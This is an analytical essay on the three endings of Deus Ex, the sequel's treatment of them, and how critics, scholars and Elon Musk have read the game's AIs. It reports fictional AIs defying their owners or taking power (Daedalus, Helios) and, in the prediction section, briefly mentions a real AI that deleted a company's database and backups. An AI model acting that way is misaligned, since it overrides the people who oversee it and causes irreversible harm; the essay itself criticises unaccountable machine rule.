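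Page's rise is perhaps the strongest objection to Everett's plan. He was once DeBeers's protégé, and in an old e-mail DeBeers advises him on how to spend Majestic 12's research money and promises to consult Dowd and Everett. So the Illuminati once had the secret rule by several leaders that Everett wants to restore, and one of their own people used a plague to take over. Everett doesn't say what would prevent this from happening again. He also assumes he can make Helios serve him, although he failed to foresee what his own Daedalus would become.

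### The choice the designers left open

The player can choose between these plans at the last moment, because the designers kept the ending independent of everything before it. If earlier conduct had counted, a player who was rude to Tong in Hong Kong might have reached Area 51 twenty hours later and found Tong's plan unavailable, for a reason he couldn't have guessed at the time.

JC can begin one plan and switch to another. According to crazyrabbits, Everett urges JC to think again if he starts either of the other plans, and Tong tells him he is wasting his time if he shuts down the fusion devices. Just before Sector 4, Paul appears and discusses the choices with JC. If Paul has died, Savage takes his place and speaks most of the same lines.

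Walker had remembered the game as springing three endings on him, and was surprised to find he was wrong. The reasons for each choice build up from the first mission, in arguments with bar staff and in the speeches of people like Page and Everett. The player also must carry out his decision in a large and confusing level, so he has time for second thoughts.

The drawback of this freedom is that JC's past actions have no effect on the final choice, where they would matter most. People at UNATCO comment on his kills after the first mission, but nothing he did in that mission affects whether he can rule the world.

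Spector originally wanted a fourth ending, in which JC would side with Page. The Deus Ex Wiki presumes that Page would then have merged with Helios and JC would have killed Everett. According to a 2001 interview with Harvey Smith and several colleagues, the developers ran out of time. A trace of the idea remains in the finished game, where Page pleads with JC and offers him total control of Europe. crazyrabbits found unused lines in which a Chinese officer on a ship in the Brooklyn shipyard is gracious to JC. They may be left over from a related plot in which the player could stay loyal to UNATCO.

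The missing ending would have let players compare Helios merged with JC to Helios merged with Page, and see how much the choice of human matters. If the two worlds had turned out much alike, Francis's argument would have failed. The wiki traces the idea of the merger to the earlier *Majestic Revelations*, in which JC could have merged with Adam.

### The ending nobody proposes

JC tells Helios in their first debate that people should put their institutions back in order, but none of his allies proposes this. It would have some chance of success. According to a news report in *Deus Ex* a day after the declaration of martial law in the United States, the governors of Colorado, Texas and California have refused to comply or to recognise Simons's authority. General Ed Garner has said on a live broadcast that he will not order anyone to use potentially lethal force against unarmed civilians. Simons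 has dismissed him, and the Secretary of Defense has resigned in response.

The governors hold public office, or did until that morning, and they are resisting Majestic 12 without help from a secret society. JC could kill Page exactly as Everett recommends, leave the uplink locks closed, and send the governors Helios's archives. Switching off four fusion devices does not in itself put the Illuminati in charge. They take over only because the closing scene has JC go along with Everett.

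Under this plan, the governors would inherit the most powerful surveillance system ever built, and one of them might well decide to keep it. They also govern only parts of one country, while the network serves the whole world. But unlike anyone in the table, they answer to voters and courts, at least in principle.

The omission is relevant to a disagreement about whether designers can keep their own views out of a game. In PC Gamer's *Deus Ex devs say they weren't trying to make a statement*, an article for the game's twenty-fifth anniversary, Spector calls his own view of the right future for humanity "irrelevant". He wanted players to act and then see the world that resulted. Joshua Wolens, who wrote the article, doubts that developers can keep their views out, because those views affect the choices they allow. He finds *Deus Ex* "fundamentally a pretty liberal game" beneath its radical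 factions, and quotes JC's line, "When due process fails us, we really do live in a world of terror."

Wolens is right about the choices. Spector's team didn't tell players which of the three futures to prefer, but it did limit them to those three, none of which restores due process. If the game is as liberal as Wolens thinks, it is strange that its hero never gets to act on his own opinion. The designers may have found that a meltdown or a merger makes a better last scene than restoring due process would.

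The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Deus Ex* entry agrees with Spector that the final question has no right answer. That is true in the sense that the closing scenes don't punish any choice, because they end before the player learns whether Tong's villages have enough to eat or whether Everett keeps his promises.

### How critics and players chose

The three PC Gamer writers each defended a different ending, and a fourth colleague voted for a hidden scene in which the characters dance. The three disagreed largely because they had different fears. Walker most feared concentrated wealth, Ellis feared rule by a machine, and Francis feared leaving power to the men who already had it.

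Walker's second choice was Helios. He argues that a truly benevolent dictatorship would be the fairest form of government, and although he considers one impossible, he could let it work out here because this is fantasy. This is a sensible way to choose a game's ending, but it doesn't support machine rule, because it assumes Helios is benevolent, which JC has no way to check. Walker's reasons for abandoning Tong are much better, since they depend on what happens to people when they can't communicate.

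Forum discussions can supply further reasons, but they are poor evidence of what most players did. In *Choice* (St. Martyne, 2008), a thread on the game database MobyGames, five of the seven people who state a preference prefer Tong's ending, two prefer Helios, and none prefer Everett. These seven chose to discuss an eight-year-old game, and they are too few to represent its million buyers.

Some of the players' reasons concern power. St. Martyne chose Tong's ending because people must be free to make their own mistakes, and expected a society run by Helios to stagnate. Another player asked who a "benevolent" dictator would be benevolent to. One of the two who preferred Helios had considered the dark age but concluded that history would repeat itself, which is a serious objection to Tong's claim that he can end world rule for good.

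Some players chose Tong's ending for reasons that have little to do with politics. One hated Tong's idea but chose it because he found Tong nicer than the others. Another enjoyed the irony of shutting down communications in a game that consists of receiving information in one's head, and felt he was finally freeing JC from the irritating voices.

A player called Slug Camargo played all three endings from one saved game. He liked Tong's best and found Helios's reasoning better than he had expected, but the Illuminati ending shocked him most. Afterwards he looked out of the window and thought that this sort of thing could be happening right now, or could have happened yesterday.

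## What the sequel made of the three endings

Ion Storm released a sequel, *Deus Ex: Invisible War*, in December 2003. Smith directed it, Spector supervised, and Pacotti again wrote the script, this time with Sarah Paetsch. The story takes place in 2072, twenty years after JC reached Area 51. The player controls Alex D, a clone from the same programme that produced JC and Paul.

### All three at once

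*Deus Ex: Invisible War* combines all three endings of the original game. GameSpot's *Deus Ex: Invisible War Hands-On Impressions* (2003) reports that Spector and Smith explained this to a visiting journalist, and calls the question of which ending happened one of the biggest on fans' minds. According to the official guide, as quoted by the Deus Ex Wiki, JC destroyed the telecommunications network, merged with Helios, and intended to work with the Illuminati to rebuild society. Smith found the combination more interesting than any single ending, according to a GameSpy preview cited by the wiki. He chose it for the story, so the choice doesn't imply anything about which plan was right. Combining the endings also meant that Ion Storm didn't have to tell most players that their ending never happened.

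The three plans are hard to reconcile. Tong meant to blow up the base and destroy Helios with it, while Everett wanted to keep the base. The sequel's writers let the merged JC survive the blast, but he and the Illuminati both lose the network through which Helios meant to govern.

The Cutting Room Floor's *Notes:Deus Ex* reproduces an early script of the sequel, which may be worded differently from the finished game. In the script, Tong has sent an AI called Ava Johnson to fly a helicopter from Hong Kong and pick up JC near Area 51. She left in 2052 with orders to keep looking until she was certain he was safe. Twenty years later she is still looking, and her map shows an international airport near Cairo where there is now a landfill.

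Because all three endings happened at once, none of the plans got a fair test. A sequel also needs conflict, and if the merger had worked, Alex would have grown up in a well-run world with little for a player to do. The fact that all three plans went wrong is therefore weak evidence of what the writers thought of them, and how each one went wrong is better evidence.

### The Collapse

The loss of the network led to a worldwide period of war and economic depression called the Collapse. Commercial flights stopped and, according to the early script, never resumed. Major capitals became city-states with walled enclaves built and governed by the World Trade Organization (WTO). The poor live in slums outside the walls. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Deus Ex* entry compares the setting to that of Neal Stephenson's *The Diamond Age* (1995), a novel in which nanotechnology is everywhere and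 people live in separate enclaves.

Tong had asked for an age of city-states, and in a sense he got one. PC Gamer calls the result "rubbish" and takes the lesson to be that people who start again from scratch can't count on an enlightened government, because corporations spread faster than governments. Tong had worried about who would control the network, but he said much less about who would control the food and the walls once the network was gone.

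The blackout didn't last either. As one of the players on MobyGames had more or less predicted, global communication eventually returned, and that made it possible for somebody to rule the world again.

Tong doesn't deserve all the blame, because according to the guide, JC and Paul couldn't protect governments from warlords or from the damage Majestic 12 had done. The writers also treat Tong better than his idea, making him head researcher of ApostleCorp, the Dentons' secret organisation, by 2072. He is working there on a technology that JC wants to put into every human body. The technology would reach the whole world, so the writers have made Tong drop his best argument against the old network.

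### Two rivals with the same owners

The guide says the Illuminati lost all means of controlling nations and peoples. Chad Dumier and Nicolette DuClare, the daughter of Everett's partner Beth, rebuilt the society after the Collapse, although both had once fought it.

The Illuminati rule through two organisations that appear to be enemies. Dumier heads the WTO. DuClare, known as Her Holiness, leads the Order, a religion that combines several faiths and draws its support from outside the enclaves. A person who hates the WTO can join the Order and still be under Illuminati control. *PC Gamer* adds that the quarrel keeps everyone too busy to start a real war or wonder who is behind it. *Gamer Theory*, a book put online by the Institute for the Future of the Book, describes the two organisations as masks and the trick as classic conspiracy theory.

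Most members don't know that the conflict is staged, and people can die in it. In the early script, Alex visits a weapons laboratory near Seattle with orders from both sides. The WTO wants the plans for a new gun, and the Order wants its inventor dead.

When Alex accuses the two leaders of deceiving the world, DuClare replies that business and idealism conflict in every society, and that she and Dumier plan to develop both and then combine them in an open, secular society. Dumier says the average citizen among billions is never free anyway. DuClare promises people "a sense of freedom and a prosperous world". Everett called his conspiracy compassionate, but his successors offer the feeling of freedom in place of freedom itself. Dumier isn't afraid of exposure, because he thinks most people would laugh at him if he confessed in public.

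The arrangement lets the Illuminati rule without the old surveillance network, but it doesn't protect them from insiders like Bob Page, who turned on the older generation with a weapon of mass destruction. Saman, a leader of the Order, turns out to lead the Knights Templar, who want to rid the world of biomods, the nanotechnological implants of the 2070s. The Templars destroy Chicago with a nanite bomb and take DuClare prisoner. The writers apparently regarded betrayal from within as a lasting weakness of secret rule, since they used it in both games.

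### JC in Antarctica

The merger with Helios failed because JC's augmentations clashed with the AI, leaving him in a coma-like state. According to the Deus Ex Wiki's plot summary, he has been in suspended animation in Antarctica. ApostleCorp tried to develop biomods that would complete the merger. Paul tested them on himself, but his body rejected them, and his colleagues had to freeze him to save his life. Alex's body accepts the improved version. Alex then travels to Antarctica, works through a series of JC's memories and uses the new biomods to repair the merger.

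Helios's illness exposes a practical weakness of government by a single being, since the government stops when that being does. It gives no evidence about whether Helios would have become a tyrant, as a player might have feared.

JC's opinions have changed by the time he wakes. In the first game, he told the bartender in Hong Kong that the separation of powers was strong because it allowed for the petty ambitions of individuals. In the early script, he describes its purpose in nearly the same way but finds the West's pride in its agencies and procedures "comical". His new view is close to the one Helios defended against him in Area 51.

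Dumier says Helios devoured JC long ago. When Alex asks how much of him is a machine, JC answers that he is a single consciousness and that nobody could draw a line between man and machine. TV Tropes says Dumier is wrong, but adds that players pursuing the Helios ending can't hear the dialogue that proves it, so they have to decide whether to trust JC without it. GameBanshee's walkthrough describes a route on which JC comes back to life as a mortal man and attacks Alex, so something of him evidently survived.

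Tom Francis chose Helios because he expected the human partner to supply its moral compass. The JC of the early script may have kept his mind, but he has given up the belief in checks and balances that might have restrained Helios, so the argument for the original merger still fails.

### How the link is meant to work

JC no longer proposes to govern as one man joined to one machine. He wants to connect everyone to Helios and calls the result a "pure democracy". In the early script, the plan has four parts:

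1. ApostleCorp distributes its biomods worldwide from an old Aquinas node beneath Liberty Island. Only one person in twenty can tolerate the biomods on legal sale, but ApostleCorp's version seems able to restructure any body to accept them.
2. The biomods make people equal in body and mind. JC wants everyone to be lucid, knowledgeable and emotionally sound.
3. Every home has a terminal that works as a very advanced voting booth. Through it, Helios learns what each person thinks about major legislation, at least once a day.
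4. Helios carries out all the functions of government, including making laws, enforcing them and judging cases.

In the finished game's Helios ending, the biomods give Helios access to all human thought, which is more intimate than casting a vote.

JC's best argument for the plan concerns inequality. A rich child in 2072 gets training, genetic enhancement and often augmentation, while a poor child gets whatever chance provides. JC asks whether that is freedom. Alex suggests getting rid of the technologies that divide people, and JC answers that this leads to the Templars and their massacres. He has a point, since the existing biomods suit so few people that they are bound to create a privileged class. But this is an argument for offering the new biomods to everyone for free, not for making anyone accept them or making those who do open their minds to a government.

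JC also argues that Helios could judge each case on its merits instead of ruling by general laws, because it will understand every person's life and opinions. He quotes Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America*, who held that people rely on general ideas because their intellects are too weak to grasp every case separately, while God doesn't need such ideas because he sees each person in detail.

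General rules do more than save effort, though a judge who knew everything could certainly avoid some injustices that a fixed rule produces. Suppose Helios fines one farmer for drawing water from a river and lets his neighbour draw the same amount. Under a general law, the first farmer can point to the rule and complain of unequal treatment. If Helios decides every case individually, it can always cite some difference between the two men, and neither can know in advance what he may do. Tocqueville would have been an uneasy ally for Helios, because later in the same work he warns of an immense, protective power that would keep its citizens in perpetual childhood.

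### From one human partner to ten billion

The new plan answers a serious objection to the first merger, which was that Helios would get its human understanding from JC alone. Helios would now consult the whole population, which Alex puts at ten billion. A farmer who knows that his district is short of water could tell Helios himself, rather than depend on JC to think of it. The writers seem to have conceded that one man's conscience was too narrow a basis for governing the world.

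JC's terminals let Helios consult people, but they still don't make it answerable to them. In an election, voters can show a government what they want and also remove it. The terminals only let people show what they want. If 60 per cent of the world wanted Helios to stop governing, Helios would know before anyone else. But JC doesn't mention any rule that would oblige it to stop, or any other body that could make it. Helios also does the counting, so the 60 per cent might never find out that they were a majority.

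Alex asks what happens to a person who doesn't want anyone looking into his mind. JC replies that Alex will see, on reflection, that the arrangement is for the best, then turns to Tocqueville. Alex points out that this didn't answer the question, and JC insists that it did. When Alex later asks what will happen if some people resist, JC says, "The people will recognize true equality."

Both replies are predictions that people will agree, but a right to refuse is for the people who don't. JC also intends to alter people's minds before he asks for their opinions, which makes their later approval hard to interpret. If a man objects to Helios, receives the biomods and is then content, he may have reconsidered, or the biomods may have removed his objection. Even an accurate report from Helios that he is content would not show which had happened.

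Dissent would be harder than under the original merger, when Helios could hear everything on the network but two people might still have met in a field and talked, or used something like Everett's single-use codes. If Helios has access to people's thoughts, it can learn of a plan before the planner has told anyone. It might choose to tolerate opposition, but only its goodwill would protect its opponents.

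ApostleCorp's record gives little reason to trust that goodwill. Alex grew up at its Tarsus Academy believing it was a training school, while its researchers secretly watched the students and tested biomods on them. The Deus Ex Wiki reproduces part of the file on Alex, which includes records of brainwaves during sleep, a complaint that a scan was inaccurate because the subject did not undress, and a suggestion to make students from Chicago shower before their briefings.

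Dumier calls the plan a nanite plague. He is not impartial, since he wants to keep biomods under Illuminati control, but the comparison is fair up to a point. According to Everett, the Gray Death also began as an aid to human augmentation. Both JC and Page would put machines into the bodies of people who had not agreed to it, though JC means to improve people's lives and Page meant to frighten them into obedience.

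### The choice on Liberty Island

The factions meet at the ruins of UNATCO's headquarters on Liberty Island, where Alex decides who will control Aquinas. As in the first game, earlier choices don't rule out any ending. If Alex sides with the Illuminati, they use the network to build a worldwide surveillance state that controls communication and the economy. If Alex sides with the Templars, they set up a theocracy and suppress everyone with biomods. *End of World as We Know It* (2009), a blog post on the endings, interprets the Templar ending as one where the leaders then turn on their own followers to enforce correct doctrine.

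Alex can also kill all the faction leaders. The blog post's entry on anarchy describes an outcome in which nobody wins and each person regains power over her own future. It leaves open whether this would be John Locke's peaceful state of nature or Thomas Hobbes's violent one. The game's ending is much closer to Hobbes, as war ruins the Earth and only the Omar, cyborgs who share a single mind, are left to inherit it.

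The Helios ending looks attractive next to these futures. PC Gamer's writers treat the sequel as Ion Storm's verdict on the original three plans. In their reading, it rejects Tong's plan, is neutral on the Illuminati's and strongly favors Helios's, whose ending seems to them to show a perfect society. But Alex asks JC about privacy and resistance and gets no proper answer, which suggests that Pacotti and his colleagues had reservations about JC's plan. According to TV Tropes, players still argue about whether the ending shows the first true democracy or total control.

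The sequel's writers again left out the repair of democratic institutions. JC argued for it in his first debate with Helios, but in the early script of the second game he argues against it. Alex asks him the right questions but doesn't argue for repair.

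## How the game has been read and cited in debates about AI

People have admired *Deus Ex* for more than twenty-five years, but few have used its AIs to argue about real ones. The written record is mostly journalism about Elon Musk, several student theses, one conference paper, and a few essays, magazine articles and posts. No policy document or research paper on AI governance seems to rely on the game.

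Including videos would add more readings of the game to the record, but probably not more careful ones. Jimmy Maher, who writes about the history of computer games on his blog, The Digital Antiquarian, says in his article *Deus Ex* (2026) that YouTube is overflowing with videos declaring that the game "predicted the future". He complains that many such claims have little to do with the game itself or the circumstances that produced it.

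Reviews from 2000 don't help much, because critics often meant something else by "artificial intelligence". Thierry Nguyen of *Computer Gaming World* called the game's AI poor, but Maher explains that Nguyen meant the enemies who shoot at JC.

### Scholars on the AIs

The few academic readings are mainly about implants. *Human in Conflict*, a conference paper by Ahmadian Attari and Atashi from Shiraz University in Iran, compares *Deus Ex* with the shooter series *Quake*. The enemies in *Quake*, aliens called the Strogg, seem to be the opposite of everything human but turn out to have some human features. The humans also acquire Strogg qualities that help the player, until not being human becomes an advantage. In *Deus Ex*, the conflict is between people who use bionics and people who don't. The technology brings chaos and corruption, yet the player grows stronger by using it. The paper concludes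 that both series start from a belief in the special status of human beings and then undermine it.

Ahmadian Attari and Atashi's description suits *Deus Ex: Human Revolution* (2011), a prequel about the spread of mechanical implants, better than the original 2000 game, whose factions fight over a vaccine and a network. Neither the abstract nor the keywords of their paper mention the AIs. In his bachelor's thesis, Davtyan summarises their work and writes that Icarus, Morpheus and Daedalus represent how independent of humanity technology can become. This interpretation may come from the paper or be his own.

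Only Daedalus clearly supports this claim, because it turned against its owners. Morpheus has no way to act outside Everett's house. As far as the dialogue shows, Icarus does what Page wants until it merges with Daedalus.

Davtyan also credits the two scholars with observing that many science-fiction games set humans against aliens or androids, while in *Deus Ex* humans fight each other, so the game can directly question their greed and desire for control. This makes the AIs weapons in a human conflict. That description fits Daedalus and Icarus, since Everett and Page each send one into battle, but Helios has its own plan and rejects both men.

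Davtyan's own evidence comes from two playthroughs and the developers' documents. In one he played JC as a killer who obeyed every order, and in the other he avoided lethal force where he could. He records that a soldier at UNATCO praises the killer and scolds the gentler JC, while Paul and Alex Jacobson do the reverse. He reports no such difference in how Daedalus or Helios treats JC, so the playthroughs provide little evidence about the AIs.

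For Daedalus, he relies on a 1999 design document, in which Daedalus realises early on that it can't stop Majestic 12 alone. It wants a strong-willed, physically capable human ally whom a being made only of electrons could reach directly. This would explain how Daedalus chose the Dentons, which Everett's story of a classification error doesn't. It also fits the finished game, where Daedalus talks to JC through his infolink, but the document is only evidence of what the developers intended before release.

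Davtyan ends his account of the merger by asking how far an advanced AI could understand people's struggles, what society might gain from constant surveillance by something that knows all its members, and how Helios and JC would ensure that their decisions keep serving people's well-being. He doesn't answer the last question, which is about governance, and the closing scene doesn't help because Helios proposes no outside check on the new ruler.

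In the most original part of his thesis, Davtyan describes JC as a slave. Majestic 12 made JC, controlled his upbringing and activated a kill switch when he disobeyed. Davtyan treats JC's defection as a struggle for emancipation. He doesn't extend the argument to Daedalus, though he easily could, since Majestic 12 also ran Daedalus for its own purposes and deployed a replacement when Daedalus rebelled. The comparison would depend on whether Daedalus has interests that its owners could violate, and none of the game's characters raises this question.

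Sandy Appleöff Lyons and Lisa Brown Jaloza, whom Davtyan cites, interpret JC as a substitute for Jesus Christ and his implants as a means of salvation. Davtyan thinks Paul fits the part better because he preaches restraint. Players had long suspected that "JC" stood for Jesus Christ, and according to Maher, Spector confirmed it at a conference in 2017. But the name came from a friend called Denton, who was so helpful that Spector sometimes exclaimed "Jesus Christ, Denton!" The initials are therefore poor evidence of a religious allegory, though a critic could still cite the merger, in which a man becomes part of a god.

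*Future Imperfect*, a student thesis at Utrecht University, comes closer to public debate. It analyses two cyberpunk video games, examines how such stories shape what people expect of technology, and concludes that they offer a counterweight to utopian visions, particularly of human augmentation. *Deus Ex* is among the thesis's keywords, but this conclusion again concerns implants and would need separate support as a claim about AI.

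### What Musk has said about the game

Elon Musk is probably the most famous admirer of Deus Ex. He runs the car company Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. He was also a founding member of OpenAI, and in 2016 he co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants.

PC Gamer's *Elon Musk says Overwatch is amazing* reports on an interview Musk gave to Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, in about 2016. Asked to recommend a game, he named the shooter *Overwatch*. He thought most games neglected their stories, but he called the storytelling in the original *Deus Ex* "amazing". He said older games had to rely on their stories because the graphics and sound were terrible. The article doesn't quote him on AI in the game.

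*Brain implants, dark conspiracies, and digital gods* (Dodds, 2022), published in The Independent, collects Musk's later remarks, which are mostly tweets. Musk has ranked the original Deus Ex among his "all-time" favourites and said he would like to hide a copy in Tesla's in-car computers. In March 2020, as governments imposed Covid-19 lockdowns, he wrote, "Feels like the plot of Deus Ex." He later called the lockdowns "fascist", demanded "FREE AMERICA NOW" and made JC Denton his profile picture. On 28 November 2022 he posted a photograph of his bedside table with what looked like a replica of a revolver from *Human Revolution*.

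The comparison with Covid-19 works only loosely. The Gray Death is a weapon its makers release on purpose, so a literal comparison would imply that somebody deliberately released the real virus. Dodds points out that Musk has never indicated that he believes this. Musk had also spent the preceding weeks accusing world leaders of panic and predicting "zero new cases" in the United States by the end of April, whereas nobody in the game could reasonably call the plague exaggerated.

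One tweet does connect the game with his own work. In 2020 somebody asked him whether a Neuralink implant could help deaf people hear. He said yes, and that it could also extend hearing "beyond normal frequencies and amplitudes", then added, "Deus Ex." He was comparing the implant with the augmentations in the series, which give their users abilities other people lack. He didn't mention Helios or merging with an AI.

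### What Musk has said about merging with AI

Musk made his case for a merger in a 2018 television interview. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, he claims that digital intelligence will exceed biological intelligence by a substantial margin. He says that when humans became much smarter than other primates, they pushed gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees into small habitats, and he thinks AI could do the same to humans. He thinks regulation is unlikely to prevent this because governments respond slowly and steadily to a threat that grows exponentially.

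Musk's remedy is a chip in the skull, with tiny wires that connect it to the neurons. He expected this to take about ten years. The long-term aim is "a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". He says this would democratise intelligence, so that governments and big companies couldn't keep digital minds to themselves.

The merger in *Deus Ex* has nearly the opposite effect to the one Musk proposes, since one man joins Helios and the two of them rule everyone else. JC's plan in *Invisible War* is closer to Musk's because it would connect everybody, but Helios would still govern. Musk presents his merger as protection against AI, while both of the games' mergers put an AI in charge.

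The game also raises a problem for Musk's plan. JC and Paul carry implants with kill switches that Majestic 12, the organisation they are trying to escape, can trigger. If one company could switch off or alter everyone's implants, it would hold power over everyone who had one, however widely they were distributed. Musk needs to explain who would control the implants, and he doesn't do so in the remarks that Axios reports.

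### Liking the game is not evidence of influence

Dodds writes that Neuralink could easily have been the brainchild of Bob Page, and notes that Page hopes to become "a new life-form, everywhere and nowhere". Musk hopes that implants will one day let people link their minds or restore themselves from a backup after death. These similar hopes make it tempting to conclude that the game gave Musk the idea.

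These resemblances may not come from the game. Joining a mind to a machine was a common idea in science fiction before 2000, so Musk could have taken it from many other places, as the game's writers may have done. His tweet about hearing, posted four years after he co-founded Neuralink, shows that he saw a likeness by then, but not that he had the game in mind when he started the company. Good evidence would be a statement from Musk that the game inspired Neuralink, or an early company document that mentions the game. Dodds quotes neither and accepts that Musk's affection for the game may only reflect a liking for video games.

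Dodds also observes that Musk responds to social problems by building machines instead of rallying movements or electing politicians, and that *Human Revolution* likewise treats technology as the main cause of social change. So does the original game's final level, where JC decides the world's future by operating routers, reactors or power supplies. But many engineers and game designers think this way, so the parallel doesn't show that Musk learned it from the game either.

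### The writers' replies

Austin Grossman, one of the game's writers, thinks Musk has misunderstood it. He told Dodds in 2022 that Musk "plainly imagines he's the JC Denton of this world", an everyman who stands up to the elite, although Musk is the one with power. Grossman says that in the game's world a few enormously wealthy people decide the fate of humanity, and he sees the story partly as a warning against letting people like Musk run the planet. When Musk used JC's picture in 2020, many fans similarly said Musk was more like Page.

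Grossman returned to the subject in a later interview, PC Gamer's *Deus Ex's influence on Elon Musk 'may be its longest, worst legacy'*. He says the game's political weight and satire are "creepily in Elon Musk's worldview", but concedes that he "probably went a little over the top" in 2022. As a writer of the game, Grossman can say what he and his colleagues meant by Page and JC, but he has no special knowledge of how Musk formed his plans, and his remarks don't establish the influence the headline asserts.

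His complaint that Musk has cast himself in the wrong role is reasonable, but the game makes that mistake easy. Every player, Musk included, sees the world through JC's eyes. Everett, Tong and Helios all tell JC that the future depends on him. Grossman says technology entrepreneurs love fiction that glamorises hacker heroes with guns, and *Deus Ex* gives the player such a hero.

Grossman thinks JC stands out because he asks questions and can hear the answers, like Philip Marlowe, the detective in Raymond Chandler's novels. He calls JC "the sole honest, humble man in a nest of power-mad manipulators". This describes JC well until the end, when he may accept power over the world. A humble man could do that with good intentions, but he would then be in the position that makes Grossman distrust billionaires.

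According to Dodds, Grossman also explains in the 2022 interview that the endings were meant to make players uncomfortable, not satisfied, so that they would question their own biases and beliefs. Grossman adds that Musk "obviously never did". This is relevant to claims that the game recommends the merger, because at least one of the writers didn't intend any of the three plans as a happy ending. Grossman's explanation is also compatible with Spector's wish to keep his own opinion out of the choice.

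The endings seem to have succeeded only partly. They unsettled Slug Camargo, as Grossman might have hoped, but Tom Francis apparently merged with Helios without losing any confidence in his own judgment.

### Why Spector might not make it today

Spector would not discuss Musk with The Independent because he doubted it would be "fruitful". But he has said he might not want to make the game now. Dodds quotes him as saying that "the conspiracy theories we wrote about are now part of the real world", and he doesn't want to support that.

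Robert Yang, a game developer who has written extensively about this kind of game, told Dodds that a game in which every conspiracy is true might once have felt like the philosophy of 1990s hackers and slackers, but now "smells like alt-right memelord paranoia".

In PC Gamer's *Deus Ex director Warren Spector thinks that 'if someone made Deus Ex*, published almost a quarter of a century after the game's release, Spector says a version made today might be "perceived as a documentary", so he would make it quite differently. Because he would change the game, his comment is more likely a worry about the audience than a boast that the game came true. A player in 2000 could enjoy a secret plot to spread a plague as fantasy, but after Covid-19 some players might believe it.

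The conspiracy plot in Deus Ex affects how far anyone should use the game in an argument about AI. Its surveillance AI serves Majestic 12, a secret society that made a plague and controls the United Nations. Someone who cites Daedalus to warn about surveillance may also evoke the conspiracy, and critics can then dismiss the warning as paranoia. Surveillance can be dangerous without a conspiracy, for instance when an elected government collects more data than it needs and a later government misuses it.

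### Did the game predict modern AI?

The Russian magazine *Mir Fantastiki* ran an article on the prophecies of *Deus Ex* in the run-up to 2027, the year in which *Human Revolution* is set. It identifies Helios as what people would later call a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and generates more. According to the article, Helios can analyse data and produce language but can't think like a human or know what people want, so it asks JC to become its human core. The article credits Pacotti with a more realistic picture of AI than the usual stories of machines that rebel or try to become human.

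The game supports part of this. Helios says it needs JC's understanding, and JC calls it a computer program with language synthesis. But JC says that to belittle Helios, and a program can synthesise language in many ways. None of the dialogue about Helios's origins describes a system that learned to write by predicting text. Everett built Morpheus with a language of heuristics, which is closer to the older practice of programming machines with rules. Helios also chooses its own partner and starts to govern Hong Kong without orders from Page. Some modern systems take actions through other software, and the magazine mentions an AI that deleted a company's customer database and the backups, but Helios resembles such systems at most in behaviour.

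Rebellion is also more important in *Deus Ex* than the magazine's contrast implies. The article concludes that the real danger of AI is machines that don't even wish to object, rather than an uprising. Its best example is Eliza Cassan, a newsreader in *Human Revolution* who is secretly an AI and manipulates public opinion for her owners. Daedalus is a counterexample because it objects to its owners so strongly that it helps their enemies, and the people of its world are better off as a result.

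The magazine makes a similar claim about surveillance, saying that Echelon IV must have seemed fantastic to players at the time and that reality has since overtaken it. Cities have installed many cameras that recognise faces. But the game's writers were exaggerating a current controversy rather than foreseeing a new one. They took Echelon from the news, and the European Parliament had debated the real system before the game's release.

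The article also compares UNATCO's powers with the Patriot Act, which the US Congress passed in October 2001. The law made surveillance easier and widened the definition of terrorism. In the game, UNATCO gets its powers after the attack on the Statue of Liberty, and a loose definition of terrorism eventually leads Daedalus to class its owners as terrorists. The parallel is good, but the game's writers had recent events to draw on. In Vice's *2000's Cyberpunk Adventure 'Deus Ex' Really Did See the Future Coming*, Pacotti recalls that people were thinking about terrorism in the 1990s, after the bombings at the World Trade Center in 1993 and in Oklahoma City in 1995.

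The game's best-known prophecy, a Manhattan skyline without the twin towers, was an accident. Terrorists destroyed the towers fifteen months after the game's release. According to Mir Fantastiki, Harvey Smith has explained that the skyline image took up too much memory and that he erased the towers by mistake while shrinking it. When players asked about the missing towers, the developers said that terrorists had destroyed them. The magazine calls this a coincidence. A game with hundreds of details can easily seem prophetic once people know which ones to look for.

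Pacotti describes a more modest forecast to Vice. When he joined the team, he was already writing a satirical novel about biotechnology and AI, set around 2037, and was sceptical of the boom in Internet companies. Spector's idea of a future in which high technology empowers the elite struck him as "sober futurism" by comparison. Maher quotes him saying in 2014 that with "a slight shift of focus" the future could still turn out like *Deus Ex*. So Pacotti made a serious prediction about who would benefit from technology, which doesn't depend on anybody building a Helios.

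### Helios and Ellison's AM

*The Same Wound, Two Outcomes*, an anonymous essay, makes a more philosophical argument about AI by comparing Helios with AM, the supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). AM was built to run a war. It became conscious, killed almost everyone, and has tortured the five survivors for more than a century.

According to the essayist, AM suffered because it could think and create but had nothing legitimate to do after the war ended. It could only "be", in Ellison's word, and hatred gave its existence a direction. Helios describes itself as alone and stagnant, and the essayist sees this as the same condition. The essayist therefore considers them the same kind of being at different stages, separated by whether a human arrived in time, and concludes that an intelligence with no meaningful relationship to human values is dangerous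 because of its emptiness, not its power.

The text of *Deus Ex* gives this only limited support. Helios becomes less domineering when it proposes the merger, and it says it has been isolated. But when JC arrives, another human, Page, is already waiting in Sector 4 to join his mind to Helios. It matters in the game which human Helios accepts, and the essayist's single variable doesn't cover that. Helios isn't empty either, since it tells JC in their first debate that it has a directive to make the world safe and prosperous.

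The contrast between emptiness and power is also doubtful. An AI with no purpose and no access to weapons could suffer without hurting anyone. AM can torture people because it controls everything around them, and the merger would give Helios similar control. Good values would make that control less dangerous, but its extent would still matter.

The essayist could have drawn a closer parallel. In Ellison's story, AM forms when American, Russian and Chinese war computers link up, much as Daedalus and Icarus fuse. But two stories by different writers can't show what makes a real AI dangerous. The comparison is one commentator's reading, most useful as an account of what some people find hopeful in the merger.

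### Helios and Bitcoin

*Deus Ex Blockchain*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, uses the game to recommend government by AI, which it describes as "a wise and impartial mechanism" for solving the problems that human egos cause. The writer chose the Helios ending and was especially impressed by Morpheus's remarks about God and data-mining. The writer also thinks the game's makers couldn't have imagined how close they would come to the truth after Bitcoin was invented in 2009.

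Helios is impartial only by its own account, and Morpheus's remarks are weak evidence too, since Morpheus never says that such machines will govern well.

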